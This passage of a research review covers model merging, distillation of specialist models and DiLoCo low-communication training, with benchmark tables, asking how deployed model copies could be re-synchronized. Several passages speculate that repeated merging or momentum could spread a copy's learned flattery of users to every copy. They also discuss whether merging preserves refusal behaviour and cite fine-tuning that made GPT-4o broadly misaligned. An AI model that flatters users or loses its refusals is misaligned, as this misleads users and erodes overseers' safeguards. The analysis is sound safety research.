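Accuracy rose from 9.7% at $\gamma=0$ to 23.7% at $\gamma=1$. The final value was guaranteed, because adding all of the missing part reproduces the joint oracle. In between, accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of a straight line, so each bit of the missing part contributed something, and there was no threshold at which the skill suddenly appeared.

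#### How much the negative result rules out

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create a skill of this kind, but their results include a small exception. The best merge scored 3.1 points above the better parent, which is more than four standard errors with 4,265 prompts. Many of the prompts concerned the same few target models, so the real uncertainty is larger, and this was the best of many merges. Even if the gain is real, it is only about a fifth of the difference between the better parent and the joint oracle.

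The result also covers only one skill, one pair of parents and LoRA adapters. It is good evidence that merging is a poor substitute for joint training in this case, but not enough to show that this is true in general. Each parent of Sakana AI's model was already good at part of the task, whereas neither of these oracles could do much with secret words.

This limits what re-synchronized copies can gain by pooling their learning. Suppose one copy learns about a company's customers and another learns about its products. Joint training on both subjects might reveal which customers need which products, but a merge of the two finished copies might retain what each learned without connecting it. Averaging the copies more often would bring separate training closer to joint training and might help, but Zhou and Rodolà merged their oracles only once.

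If the same limit also held for harmful behavior, merging copies that each learned from one kind of data would be unlikely to produce a bad disposition that arises only when a single model learns from both kinds. That would be reassuring for safety, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

### Testing the merge itself

Damage is the most common new behavior when the merged copies have become very different. In the first test by Lee and colleagues, seven of 22 merges scored far below the base model. Merges also outperform every parent fairly often, but the gain from plain averaging tends to be small. When Hitit and colleagues averaged twelve fine-tunes, the results scored about one point above the base model. Gains were larger on tasks that needed both parents' skills, or in merges that may have exaggerated a change the parents shared.

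None of these experiments found a new, coherent harmful behavior that nobody had engineered. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of them measured only accuracy on standard benchmarks, which could miss a strange habit that a merged model had acquired.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that testing a parent is informative about the merge only if the other parents share the tested behavior. Even shared behavior can be lost, since Lee and colleagues' merge mostly lost a skill that both parents had. A network's behavior isn't a linear function of its weights, as the two-unit networks that average to zero show, so good test results for all the parents don't guarantee that their average will perform well.

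The merged model needs its own tests. Testing every possible merge of the models on a public website is infeasible, because just twelve fine-tunes can be combined in 4,083 ways. Song and Zheng also note that nobody can test even one model on every possible input. Re-synchronization is easier to test because it produces only one merged model per round. The developer can test that model before loading it into the copies, and keep the old weights in case it fails.

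The tests should include tasks that require skills from two parents at once, because a merged model is most likely to do something neither parent did on these tasks, whether useful or harmful. They should also include long, open-ended answers that people or another model read in full, because a fixed list of questions can only reveal behaviors that someone thought to test for.

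## Experiments and developer reports on merging specialists repeatedly

Copies of a deployed model would have to merge repeatedly, each time restarting from the merged model and specializing further. Most merging studies stop after one merge, but a few researchers have run the whole cycle, and some developers have used parts of it to build models they released.

### ColD Fusion

Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, wanted people who fine-tune a public model for their own purposes to improve it for everyone else, without sharing their data. One round of their method goes like this:

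1. Each contributor downloads the current shared model from a central repository.
2. Each contributor fine-tunes it on their own dataset and uploads the new weights.
3. The repository takes the plain average of the uploaded weights.
4. The average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Merging specialists repeatedly is FedAvg with a very long interval between merges and a different task for each copy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated it with RoBERTa-base, an early language model, and 35 English datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting text by topic. In each of 30 rounds, eight contributors each got a randomly chosen dataset, so each dataset came up about seven times.

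To test the shared model, they fine-tuned it once more on each dataset and compared it with the original RoBERTa fine-tuned the same way.

| Starting point for the final fine-tuning | Average gain over the original RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| A single merge of fine-tuned models | 0.92 points |
| A model trained on all the datasets together | 1.62 points |
| ColD Fusion | up to 2.33 points |

Repeated merging beat ordinary multitask training, even though no copy ever trained on more than one task at a time. In the detailed results, however, three of the 35 datasets (CB, COPA and RTE) account for about 60% of the total gain. On the other 32, ColD Fusion gained 1.1 points on average and multitask training gained 0.4, so ColD Fusion still leads, but both gains are small.

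A second test comes closer to measuring retention. Don-Yehiya and colleagues froze the merged model and trained only a new output layer for each dataset. The resulting models did better than the multitask model and came fairly close to separately fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa. The merged model had therefore kept much of what the copies learned. But the new output layers could have repaired some damage, so the test doesn't show how well the merged model would have worked without further training.

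In a version of the experiment with 24 datasets in the cycle and 12 held out, performance on the held-out datasets stopped improving around the tenth round and then dropped slightly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect the model overfit to the limited set of training tasks.

They also split one large dataset among the contributors. The more data each copy had, the closer the merged model came to one trained on all the data in one place, although they had expected copies with more data to move further apart and merge worse. The result fits the earlier finding that long separate training does harm mainly when the copies learn different things. Splitting a fixed 50,000 examples among twice as many contributors delayed convergence by about two rounds but hardly changed the final accuracy.

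*Lo-fi*, a method by Wortsman and colleagues, is an easier case. Several machines fine-tune a model without communicating, then average the resulting weights once at the end. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe it as equivalent to one round of ColD Fusion in which every copy has the same dataset, so it doesn't test merging specialists or merging repeatedly.

### Starting from the base model or from the latest merge

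A developer who keeps adding specialists has to decide which weights to start training each new one from. Dziadzio, Udandarao and colleagues (2025), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, tested this choice with the image-text model CLIP. They trained one specialist at a time on a sequence of 20 tasks drawn from 41 datasets, and used 22 other datasets to check whether the model kept its original abilities.

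The best strategy used a running average of the specialists,

$$m_t = (1-w)\,m_{t-1} + w\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the newest specialist and $w$ its weight in the merge. Each new specialist started from $m_{t-1}$, and the model put into use was $m_t$.

The starting point seems to matter because it determines whether merging shrinks earlier changes. If a specialist starts from the previous merge, $m_{t-1}$, and changes it by $\tau_t$, the new merge is $m_{t-1}+w\tau_t$. Everything already in $m_{t-1}$ stays at full size, although training may overwrite some of it. If every specialist starts from the base model instead, each merge multiplies all earlier changes by $1-w$. With $w=0.5$, the first specialist's change is still at 50% of its size after five merges if each specialist starts from the previous merge, but at 3% if each starts from the base model.

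The drawback is that the merged model can move further from the base model with every merge. This may matter in long sequences, but Dziadzio and colleagues contradict themselves about their 100-task experiment. They report in the main text that starting from the running average remained best, but in the appendix that starting from the base model was better overall, because starting from the average retained too little of CLIP's original ability. They had reused the value of $w$ that worked best for 20 tasks, which may be too high for 100.

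The choice of merging rule hardly affected accuracy. When seven rules were tested with the best strategy, the differences in how much the models learned were no larger than those between repeated runs of one rule. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, however, the rule strongly affected how much misalignment remained after merging.

Dziadzio and colleagues also compared merging with replay, in which a single model keeps training on each new task mixed with old data. Replay scored 59.1% overall. The best merge of specialists that had all started from the base model scored 54.6%. Adding old data to the specialists' training raised this to 58.2%, and giving recent specialists more weight raised it to 58.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the specialists some data in common.

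In larger models, the running average did better relative to continued training. In versions of CLIP with up to 1.4 billion weights, it learned new tasks about as well as continued training did and kept the original abilities as well or much better. But the specialists were trained one after another, so no two trained in parallel from the same merge. The experiment is therefore good evidence about accumulating skills over time but weaker evidence about reconciling diverged copies.

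### Devices that merge without becoming identical

Copies on different devices may need to stay different. *Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging* (Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) considers image classifiers on devices that operate under different conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures. Powerful devices adapt their copies by ordinary training and send them to a server. The server keeps only the largest changes and compresses the changes that several copies share.

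A device with too little memory for training then builds its own blend. It slightly shifts the mixing factors in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs the model with each setting, and moves the factors toward the setting that gives more confident predictions. Mitsuzumi and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and used much less memory than ordinary training.

The devices share what they have learned, but they do not all get the same model back. That would suit copies whose local conditions differ. However, it could fail to preserve dispositions, because a blend that makes the model more confident could also make it less careful.

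### Two rounds of merging in Command A

The AI company Cohere used the cycle to build a released model with 111 billion weights. According to *Command A* (2025), the process had three stages:

1. Separate teams fine-tuned experts in areas such as code, reasoning and safety, all starting from one general instruction-following model. Cohere merged them with a weighted average.
2. The teams trained a new set of experts from that merge, this time on preferences between better and worse answers. Cohere merged these too.
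3. Cohere trained the result further, in a stage it calls polishing.

Cohere's main reasons for merging are organizational. Teams could work at their own pace and choose their own training settings and amounts of data, which would have been hard to combine in one run. Merging also takes little compute, so Cohere could quickly rebalance the model by changing an expert's weight. Testing took more resources, because 500 separate measures informed the final model.

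Cohere chose the mixing weights by manual search. More complicated merging methods, including SLERP and task vectors, brought no significant improvement. Raising an expert's weight usually improved the model in that expert's area, but the losses in other areas were much harder to predict.

Cohere looked for experts that damaged others by making merges that left out one expert at a time. Small differences in style or formatting were enough to cause this, so every expert also trained on a little data from other areas. The experts with the best reasoning scores sometimes produced worse merges. Cohere concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than each one's performance.

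The report is less encouraging about whether merging preserves dispositions. Cohere had a dedicated safety expert model, but says that polishing after the merging did the most to make the model respond safely and helpfully. Polishing was also meant to repair artifacts of merging, so the released model's behavior is weak evidence about what the merges preserved.

### Distilling specialists into one model

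Many recent developers still train specialists separately but combine them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the technology company Xiaomi, describes the version now in common use, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The teachers are specialists in areas such as coding, mathematics and safety. A student model answers a prompt, and the specialist for that area computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal for a token is

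$$\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}.$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely in that context.

Xiaomi's stated reason is that merging weights often improves one capability while weakening another, whereas distillation preserves the best teacher's performance in every area. Its own results only partly support this.

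| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched the mathematics teacher but gained only about a third of the web-research teacher's advantage, and its creative writing got worse. The comparison covers 12 tests and doesn't include a weight merge. None of the tests measures safety, although one teacher was a safety specialist.

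Other developers give different reasons:

- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstaining from answers. It prefers distillation on the student's own answers to fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, because a student that sees only the latter never learns what to do after its own mistakes.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers could train and test each separately before combining them.

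Merging offers the same independence, so that doesn't explain why a developer would choose distillation. The clearest disadvantage of distillation is the computing resources it needs. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers had 250 billion weights each and didn't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system had to swap them in and out.

Developers also used distillation for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), which had seven specialists. Distillation can also reduce performance. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

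Like merging, distillation can be part of a cycle. Xiaomi suggests that a distilled student could become the starting point for better specialists, which would then teach the next student. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes its distillation as iterative.

### When merging is good enough

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. Each had gone through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. On average, the specialists scored 3.6 points higher in their own areas than the starting model. The table shows how much of that gain each method kept.

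| Method | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 37.1% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Basic distillation | 30.0% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0% |

The plain average scored below the starting model in two of the six areas. But basic distillation did worse than TIES, so distillation isn't enough by itself. Liang and colleagues' method first averages the starting model with all six specialists. It then distills the specialists into the merged model, using questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't. If some skills still lag, it merges the specialists for those skills in again and distills for ten more steps.

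Merging before distillation helps because a student learns little from a teacher that would write something completely different. For general reasoning, the student and its teacher shared 69% of their 32 most likely next tokens before the merge and 75% after it. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) likewise merges specialists before distilling them. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) keeps adjusting the specialists' mixing factors throughout distillation.

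The advantage over merging may be limited to specialists that have diverged a lot. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), weight merging recovered 99.0% of the teachers' gains in a model with 8 billion weights and 87.3% in one with 1.7 billion. Liang and colleagues attribute such results to the way most studies train their specialists, using only reinforcement learning in one area, which keeps them close to the starting model. Liang and colleagues tested their method mostly on internal benchmarks, so other researchers can't easily check the numbers, but the explanation agrees with the evidence that copies get harder to merge as they specialize.

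*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, to second order, this kind of distillation has the same objective as Fisher-weighted averaging. A second-order approximation is usually accurate only for small changes, so merging is probably a good substitute for distillation only when the specialists are close together.

Frequent merges could therefore make distillation unnecessary for re-synchronizing copies. A developer who lets copies specialize for months should probably plan for some training after each merge.

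### Dispositions over many cycles

None of these studies tracked a disposition such as refusal through many merges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured accuracy on text classification, and Dziadzio and colleagues measured how well CLIP recognized and retrieved images. Liang and colleagues' six areas don't include safety.

Experiments with a single merge can't fill this gap, because repetition could change the outcome. Suppose that eight copies re-synchronize by plain averaging. The data of one copy move a certain weight to 1 in every round, while the other seven have no data that affect it. The first merge sets the weight to 1/8 in every copy. In the second round, one copy moves it to 1 again and the others leave it at 1/8, so the next merge is higher. After $n$ rounds the weight is

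$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^n,$$

which is 0.66 after eight rounds and 0.98 after 30. If the other seven copies' training returned the weight to 0 each time, it would stay at 1/8 after every merge.

This may be how ColD Fusion accumulated skills from so many datasets, although each merge kept only an eighth of a contributor's change. The same process could spread an unwanted trait. If one copy learned to flatter its users, merging it once with seven ordinary copies might make the flattery too weak to notice. But if its users kept rewarding flattery and nothing in the other copies' training opposed it, repeated merges could eventually make every copy flattering.

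Refusal examples in every copy's data could counter such drift, and so could a fixed teacher. Liang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the merged model to limit how far the student moves during distillation, and NVIDIA devoted 10% of the distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super to a similar "self-anchor". If the cycle is repeated, the frozen copy should be one saved before the first round, for the same reason AlignMerge's reference model should stay fixed.

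Researchers could test all this by running ColD Fusion on an assistant that refuses harmful requests and giving one contributor data that weaken its refusals. They would run the experiment twice, with and without refusal examples in the other contributors' data, and measure the refusal rate after every round.

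## What large training runs show about how rarely copies can synchronize

Companies that train one language model in several data centers have a reason to let copies train separately, because the links between the centers are much slower than those inside them. Much of the evidence on how long copies can go between merges comes from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a variant of FedAvg that Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023).

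### How DiLoCo works

One round goes like this:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights, $\theta^{(t)}$, and takes $H$ steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. This is the inner optimizer.
2. The copies exchange their changes and average them:

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\theta^{(t)}-\theta_k^{(t,H)}\right).$$

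3. An outer optimizer treats this average as if it were a gradient. It keeps a running total $v$ of past averages, called momentum, and uses it to update the shared weights:

$$v\leftarrow\mu v+\Delta^{(t)},\qquad \theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\left(\Delta^{(t)}+\mu v\right).$$

4. Every copy loads $\theta^{(t+1)}$ and starts the next round.

With $\eta=1$ and $\mu=0$, the third step gives the plain average of the copies, as in FedAvg. Douillard and colleagues got their best results with $\eta=0.7$ and $\mu=0.9$. If the average change is the same in every round, the outer optimizer with these settings eventually moves the shared weights by $0.7/(1-0.9)=7$ times that change each round, so the copies restart from a point beyond their average. Plain averaging performed poorly in the same tests, so DiLoCo's success is only indirect evidence for using plain averaging to re-synchronize copies.

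The copies also don't become fully identical, because each keeps its own AdamW statistics, which summarize its recent gradients. Sharing these statistics as well tripled the traffic without significant improvement.

### How much traffic a longer interval saves

A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 GB at two bytes per weight. Copies that synchronize at every step have to exchange about 20 GB each time. If they synchronize every 100 steps ($H = 100$), each exchange is still about 20 GB, but the average falls to 0.2 GB per step.

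In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how much network bandwidth training needs at different synchronization intervals. They assumed that a 10-billion-weight model takes 0.8 seconds per step. To spend at least half the time computing, a system that synchronizes at every step needs a link of about 105 gigabits per second. That falls to 16 gigabits per second if it synchronizes every 10 steps ($H = 10$), to 1.4 with $H = 100$ and to 0.5 with $H = 300$.

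Lengthening the interval between synchronizations from 1 step to 100 reduces data transfer by 19.8 GB per step, while going from 100 to 500 saves only another 0.16 GB. Developers of these systems so have little reason to try intervals of many thousands of steps, which may be why few have.

### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained a small language model with 150 million weights on C4, a dataset of web text. After 24,000 steps they made eight copies and trained them for another 64,000 steps, merging them every 500 steps. Each copy trained on its own cluster of related texts. The table shows each model's perplexity, where lower is better.

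| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Data processed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch size, synchronized at every step | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight copies, synchronized every 500 steps | 8× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary training that communicated 500 times as often. The comparison favors DiLoCo, because ordinary training suffers when the batch gets much larger, as Charles and colleagues later found. A single copy that took eight times as many steps on the same amount of data did better than both, though it also took eight times as long.

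Douillard and colleagues tested merge intervals of up to 2,000 steps and describe the loss of quality as very mild up to 1,000. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with a merge every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

Giving the copies different data also did little harm. Eight copies trained on separate clusters of text reached a perplexity of 15.02, and eight trained on randomly divided text reached 15.08. The copies trained on random text splits learned faster at first, but the difference disappeared by the end of training.

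In the harshest test, each copy had a 50% chance of missing each merge. A copy that missed one kept training from its own weights. Over 128 rounds, a copy would typically miss about six merges in a row at some point and train alone for about 3,500 steps. Training became less stable, with temporary jumps in perplexity, but the final perplexity was only 2.1% higher, even when the copies had different data.

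### Synchronizing one part at a time

DiLoCo still needs a fast link at the moment of the merge, when the copies exchange all their weights at once. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to reduce this burden:

- **Fragments.** They divided the model into groups of layers and merged one group at a time. With two groups and $H = 100$, for example, the first merges at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250.
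- **Overlap.** The copies keep training while the data travel, and blend in the merged weights when they arrive.
- **Compression.** The copies send each change as a 4-bit number.

With this schedule the copies are never identical, because when one group of layers has just merged, the others have been drifting apart for many steps. This had almost no effect on the loss. With two copies of a 1-billion-weight model, $H = 100$ and 250 billion tokens of text, streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss as ordinary training, 2.45, while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418.

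The benchmark scores were more mixed. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two tests of common sense but lower on a test of school science (41.9% against 44.2%). The gap on the science test could be chance, since the two methods had tied on it after 100 billion tokens.

Small changes to the recipe can matter more than the interval does. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried using the overlap without the fragments in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with $H = 100$, and after about 500 steps with the shorter interval of $H = 30$. The paper concludes that merging in fragments is crucial for coping with outdated information.

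### Model size and the number of copies

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with up to eight copies merged every 30 steps, and tuned the settings separately for each combination of model size and number of copies. They then used the trends to choose settings for two larger models. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

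| Model size | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

(For four copies at 4 billion weights, the published table says +0.18%, but the losses next to it, 2.230 and 2.224, give +0.27%.)

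The column for one copy shows the effect of DiLoCo's outer optimizer alone, because a single copy has nothing to merge with. Adding this optimizer, which applies momentum every 30 steps, beat ordinary training at every size. Comparing several copies with ordinary training therefore mixes the optimizer's benefit with the harm from merging. Compared with one copy, eight copies did 4.0% worse at 35 million weights and 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion.

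Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo does better relative to ordinary training as models grow. This is clearly true up to 2.4 billion weights, but from there to 10 billion the loss with four copies stays about 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. Their fitted curves imply that at 10 billion weights, four copies should have had a loss about 0.35% lower than ordinary training, but in the actual run it was 0.29% higher. The curves also predicted a loss of 2.02 for ordinary training, which reached 2.09. That 3% error is small for such a forecast, but it is about ten times the gap between the two methods, so the curves are weak evidence about which method will have the lower loss at larger sizes.

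A gap of 0.3% is still very small, so merging works when four copies of a 10-billion-weight model train separately for 30 steps between merges.

The team also varied the synchronization interval $H$ from 1 step to 300. Loss was highest at $H = 1$. Across the longer intervals, it rose with $H$, but more slowly in larger models. The poor result at $H = 1$ isn't evidence against ordinary training, because DiLoCo with $H = 1$ also applies the outer optimizer at every step. The best outer learning rate $\eta$ rose with the interval and with the number of copies, which is surprising because copies that have drifted further apart would seem to need a lower rate.

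### Copies that run at different speeds

Ordinary DiLoCo makes every copy wait for the slowest one. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the model into 24 fragments of similar size. Then:

1. Each copy trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer.
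2. At every step the syncer merges one fragment, so each fragment comes up every 24 steps. It needs a report from only one copy, but waits briefly so that others can join in.
3. It gives more weight to copies that have processed more text since the fragment's last merge, and applies an outer optimizer as DiLoCo does.
4. Each copy replaces its own version of the fragment when the merged one arrives.

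The main test used eight copies of a model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The average score on text benchmarks was 69.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image benchmarks, the averages were 58.8 and 58.7. The team then simulated 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds. The text scores barely changed, at 69.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with ordinary training. But Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its computing time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

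The brief wait in the second step was essential. In a smaller test, the team ran copies on two types of chip with different speeds. When the syncer never waited, it mostly merged one copy at a time, and the average image score was 25.7. With the brief wait, the score was 37.0, about the same as the 37.6 reached when the syncer waited for all eight copies. So copies can be somewhat out of step, but merging works well only when it combines several of them at once.

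A copy that has been away for a long time loads the weights and optimizer statistics of a healthy copy instead of merging its old weights, and the system limits this recovery to 24 steps. This makes sense for a machine that has been idle and has learned nothing in the meantime. But a deployed copy that had spent the same period learning from its users would lose everything it had learned.

### Runs across regions and over the internet

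Most of these results come from simulations in which the copies train in one place but communicate as if they were far apart. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also trained eight copies of a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it did with all the copies in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team had not reserved extra bandwidth, and notes that a serious attempt at ordinary training would do so. This test measured speed, and the report gives no loss for it.

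Others have trained whole models this way. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights using DiLoCo. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with a variant of DiLoCo. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B, but that comparison doesn't measure how much better Covenant-72B would have been if its copies had synchronized at every step.

DiLoCo doesn't always match ordinary training, either. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, the version tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) performed worse during pretraining, and later fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

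The controlled comparisons are easier to weigh side by side:

| Experiment | Model size | Copies | Steps between merges | Result, with ordinary training second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, original DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | perplexity 15.02 and 15.30 |
| Douillard and colleagues, streaming | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | loss 2.45 and 2.45 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | loss 2.096 and 2.090 |
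| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | text score 69.8 and 70.1 |

The interval of 500 steps comes from a model that is tiny by current standards, and the best tests of larger models merge the copies much more often. Larger models might well tolerate 500 steps, since lengthening the interval raises the loss less as models grow, but the evidence that they would is an extrapolation.

### How different the copies are when they merge

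The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the copies' weight changes were almost orthogonal to each other across most of the model. Averaging shrinks such changes, as it did with Hitit and colleagues' fine-tunes. The average is about 35% as long as a typical copy's change with eight copies, and 25% with sixteen. The team therefore averages the directions and lengths separately, so that the merged change is as long as a typical copy's. With sixteen copies of a 2-billion-weight model, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

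It may seem odd that nearly unrelated changes can merge so well. A simple model helps here. Suppose that every step moves each copy a little in a direction common to all copies, plus a random amount that depends on the batch of text it happened to draw. The common part grows in proportion to the number of steps $H$, but the random part grows only with $\sqrt H$, because random movements partly cancel. If the random part of one step has $r$ times the squared length of the common part, the cosine similarity between two copies' changes after $H$ steps is about

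$$\frac{H}{H+r}.$$

With $r = 500$, the similarity is 0.05 after 24 steps and 0.5 after 500. At 24 steps, the common part makes up only 5% of the squared length of one copy's change. In the average of eight copies it makes up 28%, because the random parts partly cancel, so the merge at this stage discards mostly noise.

Measurements by Douillard and colleagues fit this picture. The changes in their eight copies became more similar with longer intervals between synchronizations, which surprised them, and they suggest the same explanation. The changes were less similar when the copies trained on different clusters of text, and less similar with eight clusters than with four. Part of that difference is what each copy has learned about its own texts, so more time apart won't average it away.

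This makes cosine similarity a poor warning sign. The task vectors of specialists are also nearly orthogonal, but the differences between those copies are the specialists' skills. Merging could remove only noise from one group of copies and valuable learning from another, even if both groups had the same cosine similarity.

It may also explain why rules designed for merging specialist models do badly here. If most of what is unique to one copy is noise, a rule that protects it makes the merged model worse. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tried TIES and Iso-C, and both did worse than averaging. Douillard and colleagues had tried a rule like TIES in the original DiLoCo, with slightly worse results.

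### From pretraining to deployed copies

These results are encouraging for copies that learn the same thing from similar data, but copies of a deployed assistant would differ from these in several ways that could make merging harder.

Even the copies trained on separate clusters of text were learning to predict the next word of ordinary web pages. One might get more pages about sport and another more about cooking, but their training data didn't require them to learn opposite responses to the same prompt. The tests measured perplexity on general web text. Nobody checked whether the merged model retained the content of the cooking pages as well as the copy trained on them, so the results provide little evidence about retention.

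The learning rate in a training run also falls toward the end, reaching 5% of its peak in the study by Charles and colleagues. Smaller steps reduce the bias from client drift, so final scores are measured when merging is easiest. Copies that kept learning from users indefinitely would have no such point unless their developer lowered the learning rate before each important merge.

The outer optimizer could amplify changes in traits that the loss doesn't measure. Suppose one of eight copies makes a one-time change of size 1 to a weight that affects how much it flatters users but not how well it predicts text. Plain averaging gives every copy a change of 1/8. With DiLoCo's usual settings, the change is 0.17 after the first merge, but momentum keeps adding to it in later rounds until it reaches 7/8, unless later training counteracts it. If all eight copies made the same change, the total would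 be 7. Further training corrects this overshoot when the change affects the loss, but may not when it doesn't. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. A developer could reduce the risk by using less momentum, though that would somewhat reduce quality.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team came closest to testing a finished assistant. They gave each of the 5-billion-weight models the same short further training, of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the models' scores after this training.

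| Pretraining method | Knowledge | Several languages | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The team describes the results as comparable or better, but both decoupled models scored about three points lower on knowledge, and their mathematics scores differed from each other by almost seven points. Models with nearly equal benchmark averages before this training can evidently have different strengths after it. None of the four tests measured refusal or any other disposition, and the copies had already become one model before the assistant training began.

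These experiments are demanding only in how much text each copy processes between merges. In the original DiLoCo tests, that was about 262 million tokens (500 steps of 512 passages with 1,024 tokens each). An assistant that writes 40 tokens a second, the speed in devrandom's estimate, would need 76 days to produce that much. But a model's dispositions can change after far less training. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on only 6,000 short coding tasks, so a copy that learned from its users could become misaligned long before it had processed 262 million tokens.
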